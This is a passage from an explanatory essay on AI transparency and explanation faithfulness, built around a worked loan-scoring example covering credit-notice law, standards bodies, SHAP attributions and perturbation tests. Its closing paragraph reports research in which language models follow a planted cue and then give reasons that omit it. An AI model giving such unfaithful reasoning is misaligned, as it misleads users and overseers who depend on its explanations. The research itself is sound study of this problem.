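US law is older and applies whether or not the lender uses AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under the rule as BankersOnline quotes it, two common answers are insufficient: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, and that she did not reach a qualifying score.

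The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. This limits completeness for the sake of understandability. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored, so faithfulness is required, as it is in the EU. The lender must disclose a true reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to her creditworthiness, but it doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her.

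Many reasons come from a standard list. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example "Too many recently opened accounts with balances", which has the code U4. An applicant can understand this wording without knowing how many accounts are too many.

Regulation B does not specify how to pick the reasons, and the choice of method can matter a great deal. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, and to report the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. In Mara's case, the lowest passing score is 90 points, for profile 110, and the obvious difference between her profile and that one is the missed payment.

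But 20 of those 90 points are for having both a high income and a clean payment record, and the lender has to count them under payments, count them under income, or split them between the two. If it counts them under payments, Mara is 40 points behind on payments and level on income. If it counts them under income, she is 20 points behind on each. In that second case, the lender could give "income" as a principal reason for refusing someone with a high income.

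Software has the same difficulty with larger models, for which SHAP and LIME can give different explanations. Fresz and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees a correct account of the model, so a lender that uses either one to write its notices still has to check that the stated reasons are the actual reasons for the decision.

### Definitions from standards bodies

Laws use words such as "meaningful" and "transparent" without saying how to measure them, and companies often look to technical standards for the details. The best-known American attempt comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should meet four principles:

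- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the process behind it.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

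NIST's first principle is weak because it sets no standard of quality, so a letter with a false or incomprehensible reason would meet it. The "meaningful" principle corresponds to understandability, and the "explanation accuracy" principle corresponds to faithfulness. NIST distinguishes explanation accuracy from whether the decision was right.

Phillips and colleagues treat completeness as a question of detail rather than a separate principle, and accept that a short explanation may be right for its purpose. Their example is a tornado warning, which leaves out the forecasters' reasons because people have to act quickly. That is sensible, but it lets a lender call a very partial explanation accurate without stating how much it omits.

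The "knowledge limits" principle belongs with reliability, and Mara's lender would fail it. Someone who has never borrowed or paid a bill has missed no payment in the last year, so the formula gives that person the same credit as someone who paid every bill on time, and explaining the score would not fix this. A system that met the principle would detect that there was no payment history and pass the application to a human.

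The international counterpart is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability from two global standards bodies. It covers ways to meet the explainability objectives of different groups, so it also starts from the audience. The same bodies' general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. This definition combines understandability with partial completeness, whereas NIST has separate principles for understanding and accuracy. Neither document is law, so a lender that follows TS 6254 does not thereby comply with the AI Act. Fresz and colleagues, writing when TS 6254 was still a draft, hoped it would help settle what "sufficiently transparent" means in the Act.

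### What Mara would receive

Suppose first that Mara lives in the EU and asks her lender for an explanation. A reply that meets the GDPR, as the Court reads it, might run like this:

> Our software refused your application, and no member of staff made the decision. It used three facts: you have a high income, you missed a payment in the last year, and you have lived at one address for five years. Income and payment record count most, and applicants who do well on both get extra points. Your income and address counted in your favour. If you had not missed the payment, we would have approved the loan. This result affects only your application to us. You can ask a member of staff to review it, give us your side, and contest the decision.

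In the United States, the lender's notice could be much shorter:

> We cannot offer you the loan. The principal reason is a missed payment in the last year. This information came from the credit reporting agency named below. The agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. You can get a free copy of your credit report and dispute any errors in it.

A real notice would also name the federal agency that supervises the lender and state that the law forbids discrimination in lending. A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the part about the credit report when the lender has used one. According to a Federal Reserve guide to the act, the notice must give the credit reporting agency's contact details and mention the right to a free copy of the report.

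The two texts serve the six goals to different degrees:

| Goal | EU reply | US notice |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | little: no weights and no threshold | less: not even a list of the facts used |
| Completeness | all three facts and their rough importance | the principal reason only |
| Understandability | Mara can predict the decision if she reapplies without a missed payment | Mara knows what counted against her, but not what would be enough |
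| Satisfaction | not required | not required |
| Trustworthiness | no evidence | no evidence |
| Safety with reliability | a human can correct a wrong decision | Mara can get a wrong record corrected |

The gap in understandability is clearest with a second applicant, who has profile 001 (a low income, a missed payment and five years at one address). A US notice to them could list income and the missed payment as the principal reasons. A year of careful payments would raise their score from 30 to 50, which is still a refusal, but would raise Mara's from 60 to 100. Neither applicant could work out these changes from a list of reasons.

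Regulation B does not prevent a US lender from adding the sentence about what would have changed the decision. The lender would have to word that sentence carefully, because Mara may wait a year before reapplying, and by then the lender may have changed the formula or the threshold.

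## Testing transparency: what has been disclosed

Neither of those letters contains the formula or the threshold. Suppose Mara's lender now publishes both on its website and starts to call its system transparent. To check that claim, an outsider can compare what the lender has released with what it runs, in four steps:

1. What has the lender disclosed?
2. Who can see it?
3. Can they verify it against the running system?
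4. What is the lender keeping back?

### Use, data, model and decision

*Transparency of What?* divides algorithmic transparency into four forms, according to whether someone discloses the use of a system, its data, its model or its individual decisions. Mara's EU reply contained something of each:

| Object | Full disclosure would cover | What Mara's EU reply contained |
|---|---|---|
| Use | what the software is for and what it decides | that software alone refused her |
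| Data | where the data came from, how the lender processed it and how good it is | the three facts about her |
| Model | how the system turns facts into a decision | which facts count most, without points or threshold |
| Decision | why this applicant got this result | what counted for and against her, and what would have changed the result |

Publishing the formula and threshold completes the model row but adds nothing to the data row. *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) calls the release of source code a narrow interpretation of transparency, because outsiders also need to know how the data was produced and whether it suits the particular use. Mara's lender might have derived its formula from data on people who took out mortgages ten years ago, and a reader couldn't tell that from the formula. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) distinguishes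 such training data from the data about people that a system uses while it operates. The lender has told Mara only about the data it uses in operation.

Anyone who claims transparency also needs to specify who receives the information, and Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, treat "for whom" as a key question. A lender could call its system transparent whether it showed its formula to the public, to an auditor who had promised to keep it secret, or only to a judge, as the EU's Court of Justice allows when a company claims trade secrets.

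### What a person can inspect

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses in which people call a model transparent:

- *Simulatability*: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the procedure that learned the model, and can prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

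A secret formula could meet all three criteria, so they don't measure disclosure. They help auditors work out how much they can do with a model once they have it.

The loan formula is simulatable because a person can work out each score by addition. Mara's score is 20 + 30 + 0 + 10 + 0 = 60, ten short of the threshold, and the other seven profiles can be scored the same way. The formula is also decomposable because each term assigns a number of points to a fact or a pair of facts. Lipton warns against relying too heavily on what individual weights seem to mean, because they depend on what else is in the model. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the 10 points for five years at one address might partly reflect age, and might shrink if the lender added age to the formula.

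It is unclear whether the lender meets Lipton's last sense of transparency, because it has published its formula but not the method that produced it. If it used ordinary linear regression, a statistician can normally show that the same records will always produce the same formula. If its staff tried dozens of formulas and kept the one they liked, nobody can predict which formula they will choose at the next update.

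The philosopher of science Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency for programs that even the experts who build and use them struggle to understand, such as climate models. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, *structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and *run* transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and input data. *Contextual Trust* (2023) lists what an outsider might ask for in each case: a white paper or an outline of the algorithm, the source code with its documentation, and the logs of actual runs.

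Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others. Suppose an applicant with profile 111 applies while the credit reporting agency's computer is down, and the lender's program fills the gap in his payment record with a zero. He scores 60 instead of 100 and gets the same refusal as Mara, even though he never missed a payment. The published formula is accurate. The source code would show that the program turns gaps into zeros, but only the log would show that it did so in his case.

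Creel's examples include telescopes on balloons, where cosmic rays corrupt the stored data. Reading the program would not reveal this fault. Another example is the "risk score" that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the score counts earlier arrests, and the police arrest people of one race more often for the same crimes, the data will bias the score, and a defendant's lawyer could read all the code without finding that bias.

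The lender's formula is therefore transparent in Lipton's first two senses, and perhaps in the third, but only the repayment records could show whether it leads to good lending decisions.

### Checking the disclosure against the running system

The formula published on the website may not be the one used to refuse Mara. An auditor can check by writing a new program from the published formula, running it and the program in use on the same applications, and looking for differences. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey did something similar when they ran the same calculation through two standard cosmology packages. According to Creel, they found coding errors that cosmologists had not known about.

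Eight test applications would cover every profile in Mara's case, but the auditor needs the scores as well as the decisions, because a mistyped last term could leave every decision unchanged. With scores, five applications are enough to recover a formula of this form. Profiles 000, 100, 010 and 001 score 20, 50, 40 and 30, so the formula starts at 20 points and adds 30, 20 and 10 for the separate facts. Profile 110 scores 90, which is 20 more than the 70 points these terms give it, so the last term must be 20AB.

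The auditor should also submit some unusual applications, including one with a gap in the payment record, because the formula alone doesn't determine how the program handles gaps. A match holds only for the version tested, so if the lender can raise the threshold without telling anyone, the auditor needs dated logs or has to keep testing.

Charts supplied by the lender are weaker evidence than running the system oneself. Partial dependence plots, a common way to present a model to outsiders, show how the model's average output changes as one input changes. Knowledge at Wharton's *When AI Transparency Backfires* draws on research by Xin, Hooker and Huang (2025) into how someone could manipulate these plots to hide discrimination.

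### What the lender keeps back

Lenders have some decent reasons for secrecy, including the fear that applicants will game the system. In Lipton's example, a borrower who keeps asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount improves their debt ratio, and so their credit score, without becoming any better able to repay.

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, try to give every refused applicant a true reason while revealing as little of the model as possible. They worry about competitors who submit many applications and train a copy of the model on the answers. Explanations make copying easier, and the researchers fear that companies that can't protect a simple model will use a black box with unfaithful explanations instead.

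Their method works on models made of if-then rules. The model used by Mara's lender can be written as two such rules, one refusing anyone with a low income and the other refusing anyone who missed a payment. They define an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met. It may also contain other true facts about her. The method picks these extra facts so that the explanation applies to as few people in the data as possible, within a length limit. "You missed a payment" applies to four of the eight profiles, and adding "and have spent five years at one address" reduces that to two.

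The longer version is true in the sense that the lender refuses everyone who fits it, but Mara might conclude from it that moving house would help. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal. That wouldn't correct her mistake, which comes from an extra condition that made no difference. The system is also too small to keep secret in this way for long, since eight applications would reveal every decision it can make.

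A lender can withhold information and still truthfully claim to be transparent, provided it says what it is withholding. For example, someone could check the claim "We publish the formula and threshold, but not the training data, the code or the logs."

### Whether seeing the workings helps people catch mistakes

A loan officer who can see the formula may at least notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on apartment prices in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. The work is early but unusually careful in design, with four experiments, 3,800 participants in total, and hypotheses registered in advance.

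Participants estimated what apartments in one part of New York had sold for, with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, but the experiments varied whether the model appeared to use two features or eight, and whether participants could see its workings. In the two-feature version, the visible workings included $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

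Ten of the apartments were ordinary. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and one of these was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's price for it was much too high, because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000.

People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions (p < 0.001). They didn't follow it any more closely on ordinary apartments than people with the hidden eight-feature model did (p = 0.5), although on average everyone would have done better simply to accept the model's price. On the invented apartment, people who could see the workings generally did worse at correcting the error:

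| Experiment | People | What was different | Did visible workings make people correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | prices a tenth as high | yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | people estimated every price before they met the model | no significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | no guessing of the model's prediction; half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | yes without the warning (p < 0.001); no significant difference with it (p = 0.996) |

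Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd layout. The warning in the fourth experiment removed the difference, which fits that account. People who can work out the model's price in advance may also stick too closely to that figure. This would help explain why people did better in the third experiment, where they had their own first estimate in front of them.

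The harm was modest. Judging by the test statistics, whether people could see the formula's workings explained roughly 1–3% of the variation in their responses to the invented apartment in experiments 1, 2 and 4 (for experiment 4, only among people who did not get the warning). The participants were also members of the public recruited online, whereas a loan officer who uses the same formula every day might learn where it fails.

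In *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine themselves as five different loan applicants and to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had the wrong data, and others because its logic was faulty. One group saw a description of all the data available to the algorithm. Other groups saw which features mattered, a mixture of the two, or the mixture plus the exact rule.

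People who learned more about the inner workings were more confident that they could judge the decisions, but on average judged them worse. The plain description of the data worked best overall. It helped people challenge faulty logic, though it made them worse at spotting wrong data. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may make the error harder to notice, or that people who can see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is a good one. Mara could easily do the same and conclude that the refusal must be right because 60 is less than 70.

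Belton and colleagues call the apartment experiments the most similar work to their own, but their study is not a replication because it changed the task, the explanations and the errors. A smaller experiment, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), found a small difference in the opposite direction. In it, 280 people forecast demand for bikes, and those who could see the model's workings had a lower average error (108.8 against 115.9). The difference was not statistically significant, and the experiment measured overall accuracy, not the ability to catch a large mistake.

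A lender therefore can't assume that its officers will catch more mistakes once they can see the formula. To find out, it would have to show them the formula and test them on cases it knows the formula gets wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the workings until someone asks for them. The test could easily include all three.

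### Disclosure that serves the discloser

People can also disclose things for their own benefit. In *Challenges for Transparency*, Weller (2017) lists eight types of transparency and asks who the audience is and who gains. Six of them, such as helping a developer find faults or letting a user challenge a decision, broadly benefit society if the explanations are faithful. In the other two, a company explains a decision to users for its own gain, either to keep them comfortable enough to go on using the system or to steer them into doing something, such as buying a product.

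Some explanations of this sort are empty, and Weller cites an old experiment with a photocopier queue in which an empty reason worked about as well as a real one. A company can also choose whichever of many true explanations suits it. For example, the applicant with profile 001 has a low income and a missed payment. The lender could truthfully mention only the missed payment and offer a paid service for improving credit records, although a clean record alone would not get this applicant a loan.

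Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, agrees that disclosure can manipulate people, but argues that critics misunderstand why because they think of manipulation as exploiting a person's weakness. Klenk prefers an "indifference view". Roughly, this says that manipulators don't care whether their influence gives people good reasons, as long as it works. On this view, it matters how the lender chose its wording. If it tried ten letters and kept the one that produced the fewest complaints, without checking whether applicants learned anything useful, that suggests manipulation even if every sentence in the letter is true.

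Weller has other worries, some of which apply even to honest disclosure. Besides gaming and the loss of privacy, a company that has to release all its code and data may have less reason to invent anything. Disclosing even harmless facts can make everyone worse off. In one of Weller's examples, six cars cross a small road network in 83 minutes each until the drivers learn about a road they hadn't known existed. Each driver then takes whichever route is quickest for them, the shared stretches fill up, and every journey takes 92 minutes. Weller also warns against treating transparency as an end in itself, and would accept a driverless car that nobody fully understands if it passed its safety tests and rarely crashed.

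These are good reasons to ask who benefits from a disclosure, but weaker reasons to keep a lending formula secret. Most applicants will never read the formula, but a few outsiders will, and once they have it they don't need the lender's choice of explanation. One of Weller's six beneficial types of transparency lets an expert or regulator audit a decision in detail in this way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues provide an example. Their model's numbers distracted participants in the middle of a task, but the researchers had time to study them and saw that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They used this to design their unusual apartments, and they note that it would have been harder with a black box.

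Someone who studied Mara's formula could also find that the 10 points for five years at one address never change a decision, whatever the applicant's income and payment record. A privacy campaigner could reasonably ask why the lender collects address histories at all. Mara would not discover from her letter that these points make no difference, because it told her that her address had counted in her favour.

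This defence of disclosure depends on somebody reading what is disclosed. Kemper and Kolkman, in *Transparent to whom*, conclude that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a "critical audience". That audience also needs some power. Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes wrongly equate seeing a system with being able to understand and govern it. Larsson and Heintz cite a study of American data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, in which transparency rules at worst created only "an illusion of reform". Mara's lender could publish its formula and keep collecting addresses for years if no regulator was willing to stop it.

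## Testing completeness and faithfulness: how much of the decision is captured, and how truly

Most applicants would not read the lender's formula even if it were public, so they depend on a shorter account of it. It can leave things out, and what it includes can be false. *Components and Properties of Good Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models’ Decisions*, a guide from the Slovak research institute KInIT, uses the courtroom oath to distinguish these problems. A complete explanation is the "whole truth", and a sound, or faithful, explanation is "nothing but the truth".

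Completeness is the harder word, because people use it for at least three things:

- *Coverage*: how much of the system's behaviour the explanation accounts for.
- *Additive completeness*: whether the numbers in a feature attribution add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output.
- *Seeming complete*: whether the reader thinks nothing is missing.

The only way to measure how complete an explanation seems is to ask readers, but their answers are poor evidence of how much of the decision it covers. KInIT gives the example of a heatmap that highlights areas of a photo that led a model to label it "parrot". The highlighted areas are few, bright and sharply bounded, so the heatmap is easy to understand. But it leaves out one parrot's head, which also contributed to the label, and a viewer who doesn't already know what the model used can't notice the omission.

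### Coverage and faithfulness

Mara's lender has only eight kinds of applicant, so anyone can measure both properties by counting. Take an explanation, work out which decision it implies for each profile, and compare that with the real decision. Then:

coverage = profiles with an implied decision ÷ all profiles

faithfulness = profiles with a correct implied decision ÷ profiles with an implied decision

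| Explanation | Coverage | Faithfulness | Decisions matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approved if income is high, otherwise refused" | 8/8 | 6/8 | 6 of 8 |
| "Refused if income is low, and refused if there is a missed payment" | 6/8 | 6/6 | 6 of 8 |
| "Approved if income is high and there is no missed payment, otherwise refused" | 8/8 | 8/8 | 8 of 8 |
| "Everyone is refused" | 8/8 | 6/8 | 6 of 8 |

Researchers often report only the last column, where the income rule and the pair of rules get the same result. The income rule is wrong about two profiles, including Mara's, while the pair is never wrong but doesn't cover the two profiles that get loans. The lender could repair the pair by adding a sentence, but it would have to withdraw the income rule. The last row is a warning, since a rule that uses no information about the applicant also matches 6 of 8 decisions.

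These fractions treat every profile as equally common. If 40% of real applicants had a high income and a missed payment, the income rule would be wrong about 40% of applicants. Anyone who reports coverage or faithfulness therefore has to state which cases they counted.

They also have to state whether the explanation is of the decision or the score. "High income and no missed payment" matches every decision but gives only a rough idea of the scores. Someone who knew the average scores of refused applicants (about 42) and approved ones (95) could use the rule to guess each applicant's score, and the guesses would account for 79% of the variation in scores. Mara's score is 60, but the guess would be 42. If the lender lowered its threshold to 60, it would approve her, and the rule would no longer be perfectly faithful to its decisions.

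The lender's program adds up points rather than checking two boxes. A rule can match every decision a system makes without describing how the system makes them, and nobody can check every decision anyway when a system has many more than eight kinds of applicant.

### Two sets of attributions for Mara

A feature attribution doesn't imply a decision for anyone. It divides one applicant's score among the inputs. Write *f*(*x*) for the model's output on the applicant, *f*(*x′*) for its output on a baseline, and φ for the number given to each input. The attribution is additively complete if

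φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*).

SHAP's method of revealing inputs one at a time gives each of them a number called its Shapley value. Let *S* be the set of inputs already revealed when input *i* comes up, and *v*(*S*) the output when only those inputs are known. Then

φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*).

*v*(*S*) is awkward to calculate because the lender's formula can't run on an application with blanks in it. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes two common ways to fill the blanks, both of which average over other people. One uses only people who share the facts revealed so far, while the other uses everyone. The results can differ when facts are correlated, for instance if high earners rarely miss payments. A simpler way is to copy the missing facts from a single reference applicant.

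Suppose the lender copies them from profile 000, which has a low income, a missed payment, less than five years at one address and a score of 20. Mara also missed a payment, so revealing that fact never changes the score. Revealing her income always adds 30, because the bonus for doing well on both income and payments never applies. Revealing her address adds 10. The attributions are therefore 30 for income, 0 for the missed payment and 10 for address. They sum to 40, the difference between Mara's score of 60 and the profile's score of 20.

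Now suppose the lender fills the blanks with the average over all eight profiles. The average score is 55. If income is considered before the payment record, it adds 20 points and the missed payment then subtracts 20. If the payment record is considered first, the missed payment subtracts 15 and income then adds 15. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so income averages 17.5 and the missed payment −17.5. Her address adds 5 in every order. The three values sum to 5, the difference between her score of 60 and the average of 55.

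One more baseline is useful. Profile 110 has the lowest passing score, 90, and differs from Mara in payment record and address.

| Baseline | Baseline score | High income | Missed payment | Five years at one address | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 000 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Average of all eight | 55 | 17.5 | −17.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Profile 110 | 90 | 0 | −40 | 10 | −30 |

Every row is additively complete and arithmetically correct. Yet the top row gives zero to the missed payment, the only fact that would get Mara approved if it alone were changed. That row explains why she scored higher than someone with almost nothing in their favour, which is unlikely to be what she asked.

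The problem is worse if the lender attributes the decision instead of the score, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The lender refuses both Mara and the baseline, profile 000, so every fact gets zero. The zeros correctly sum to the difference between the two decisions, 0 − 0, but Mara learns nothing from them.

*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* lists the properties that single out SHAP among additive methods, and they make a reasonable argument for it. For example, if an input contributes more in one model than in another, its attribution must also be higher. But these properties fix the attributions only once someone has chosen the baseline and the way to fill the blanks. A lender that wants to avoid awkward questions about missed payments could choose profile 000 and truthfully report that its explanations are complete.

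Some researchers nevertheless test faithfulness by checking the sum. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that methods built to satisfy the equation pass this test trivially. It can catch software bugs but not much else.

Income and payments act together, which is part of the difficulty. Compared with the average profile, income alone adds 20, the missed payment alone subtracts 15, and address adds 5, for a total of 10. The actual difference is 5, and the remaining −5 comes from the combination of a high income with a missed payment. SHAP splits that −5 equally between the two facts. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature can't capture even some very simple functions of this kind, and proposes giving numbers to groups of features instead. For Mara that would mean a fourth number, which is manageable, but twenty inputs have 190 pairs and even more groups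 of three.

### What an attribution cannot reveal about the model

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about methods that are both additively complete and linear. Linear means roughly that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. SHAP is one such method. Another is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input on the way from a baseline to the real case. For moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet, any such method can do no better than random guessing when used to infer how the model behaves.

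A model with one input is enough to see why. Imagine two lenders that score people on income alone, with five equally common incomes and a pass mark of 70:

| Income | Lender 1's score | Lender 2's score |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 20 | 10 |
| £30,000 | 50 | 20 |
| £40,000 | 60 | 60 |
| £50,000 | 60 | 80 |
| £60,000 | 60 | 80 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

An applicant on £40,000 scores 60 with both lenders, and the average score is 50 with both. Additive completeness therefore requires an attribution of +10 for income with both. But a £10,000 raise would get the applicant a loan from Lender 2, while no raise would get one from Lender 1.

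Someone who sees only "+10" has to give the same answer about the raise for both lenders. If they answer "it would help" with probability *p*, they are right about Lender 2 with probability *p* and about Lender 1 with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities always sum to 1, so tossing a coin does just as well. The general proof relies on the same weakness. An attribution depends on the model's average over the baseline population, most of whom may be very different from the applicant. A flexible model can therefore change its behaviour near the applicant and offset the change elsewhere, leaving the attribution the same.

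This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that SHAP usually misleads. An attribution is much more informative if the auditor already knows that the score rises in a nearly straight line with income. The theorem also needs richer inputs and models than Mara's three yes/no facts, although her two sets of attributions have a similar problem. The practical lesson is to decide what one wants to know and then query the model directly, for example by rerunning the application with a higher income to find out whether a raise would help. *Sum-of-Parts* says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but direct querying is one, and it is hard to improve on when someone has access to the system and a specific question.

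*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. ("Complete" has yet another sense here, which is that the ranking puts every pair of features in order.) Suppose that income and monthly spending are nearly interchangeable, and that two equally accurate models differ only in which of the two they rely on more. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and spending first for the other, so it can't be stable, which would require the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the pair unranked. A lender that retrains its model every month could therefore send identical applicants different "main reasons" in March and April, and each might be true of that month's model.

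An attribution can also be true of the model but mislead people about the world. Suppose a lender estimates income from bank deposits, and some applicants' deposits include rent they collect from flatmates and pass on. The number of flatmates has nothing to do with repayment, but the model can use it to subtract that rent from the deposits. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all give importance to suppressor variables, and treats this as a serious fault. It is a fault if the reader wants to know who repays loans, but the attribution is correct as an account of what the model used.

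### Perturbation tests

Researchers who study a neural network rarely know its true reasons, so they can't simply compare the explanation with them. The usual substitute is a perturbation test. The tester removes the inputs that the attribution marks as important, runs the model again, and checks whether the output changes as much as it should. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines two common scores:

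- *Comprehensiveness*: the drop in the output when the top-ranked features are removed. A large drop is good.
- *Sufficiency*: the drop when only the top-ranked features remain. A small drop is good.

*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses three more, on photographs:

- *Deletion*: remove pixels step by step, most important first, and measure the area under the curve of the model's confidence. A small area is good.
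- *Insertion*: start from a blank image and put the pixels back in the same order. A large area is good.
- *Faithfulness correlation*: remove many random sets of inputs, and correlate the summed attributions of each set with the drop in the output.

All of these need something to put in place of what the tester removes, so the choice of baseline comes back. Mara's attributions are small enough to test in full. There are seven ways to remove one or more of her three facts. The table gives the faithfulness correlation over all seven, for two ways of replacing a fact:

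| Replacement for a removed fact | Attributions against profile 000 | Attributions against the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ("no") | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| The opposite of Mara's own fact | 0.86 | 0.97 |

If the tester replaces facts with 0, the attributions that assign zero to the missed payment get a perfect score, because the test and the attributions use the same baseline. If the tester flips the facts instead, the other set of attributions scores higher, even though the model and the explanations are the same.

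Larger systems have the same problem. In an experiment in *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the ranking of six attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests varied with the values used to replace removed inputs. A single published score may therefore depend as much on those values as on the explanation.

The replacement can also produce inputs unlike anything the model has seen. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tests explanations of a model that reads breast MRI scans, removing 5% of the image at a time. It compares four ways of removing a patch: making it black, making it white, filling it with the darkest value in that scan, and blocking it inside the model so that it plays no part in the calculation. The black and white values lie outside the range of brightness in the test scans. If the model's confidence drops sharply, the tester can't easily tell whether the cause was the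 loss of useful evidence or the unusual brightness of the patch. Blocking the patch avoids this problem but requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

Tests on text can also remove more information for some explanation methods than for others. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that this may unfairly penalise some methods, and corrects for the information each is expected to lose.

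Deletion tests are also hard to interpret for language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that a model may still label a review as positive or negative after someone has deleted every word that expresses a feeling, because it can rely on what it learned in training. Yet deleting a comma can change an answer. Whether the output changes is therefore only weak evidence of whether the deleted text was a reason for it. The paper recommends measuring the model's sensitivity to such edits separately and running each test more than once.

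### Forty-one families of tests

The VXAI review by Dembinsky and colleagues gives an idea of how many ways there are to test an explanation without asking people. From 362 publications they collected more than 400 measures, grouped them into 41 families, and sorted the families by seven criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Parsimony | the explanation is short |
| Plausibility | it fits what people expect |
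| Coverage | every case gets an explanation |
| Fidelity | it reflects the model's true reasoning |
| Continuity | similar cases get similar explanations |
| Consistency | repeating the process gives the same explanation |
| Efficiency | the method is quick and works on many kinds of model |

"Coverage" is much weaker here than in the loan example. A lender that sent every applicant the single word "income" would meet it.

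Fidelity is the most popular criterion. Eighteen families measure it directly and three measure it partly. Dembinsky and colleagues define it as a combination of correctness and completeness, which they accept are different ideas but find too closely linked to measure separately. The loan table is a counterexample, since it separates an explanation that is wrong about two profiles from one that omits them. Kulesza and colleagues also varied soundness and completeness independently in an experiment. Combining the two is easier to defend for a heatmap of a large network, where nobody has a full list of reasons to compare it with. But a lender usually explains its decisions in sentences, and an auditor can sample cases and count omissions and errors separately.

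The largest family of tests, with 119 references, compares explanations with a known right answer. In many of these tests, that answer is whatever a person marked as relevant, such as an outline drawn around a parrot. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this tends to measure plausibility. If a model recognises parrots by the leaves behind them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the leaves and score low.

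A better version uses a model whose workings are already known, such as Mara's formula. Someone could run the explanation software on it and check whether the output reveals that income and payments interact. A failure would be strong evidence against the software, but a pass would show only that it can handle a small formula, and the lender may want to use it on a far larger model.

Other families have weaknesses too. If two inputs carry the same information, removing one may not change the output even though the model uses it. Some testers remove the important features and retrain the model, which avoids strange inputs, but the retrained model is not the one they set out to explain. Few of the 41 families have a threshold for a good score, so Dembinsky and colleagues advise using several complementary measures and comparing the results with those of a random explanation. That comparison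 would also have revealed the weakness of the 6-out-of-8 score above.

Explanations written in ordinary language have the fewest tests. Dembinsky and colleagues found that only two of the 41 families of tests had been used directly on such explanations in the literature, although they think another 15 could be adapted.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Most early tests of self-explanations were designed to find cases where a model's stated reasons were unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues planted a hidden cue in the question, for instance by making "A" the correct option in all the worked examples. Models tended to follow the cue and then justify their answers with reasons that didn't mention it. Other researchers inserted single words into the input, or looked for errors in the written reasoning. These experiments established that reasoning text can be unfaithful.

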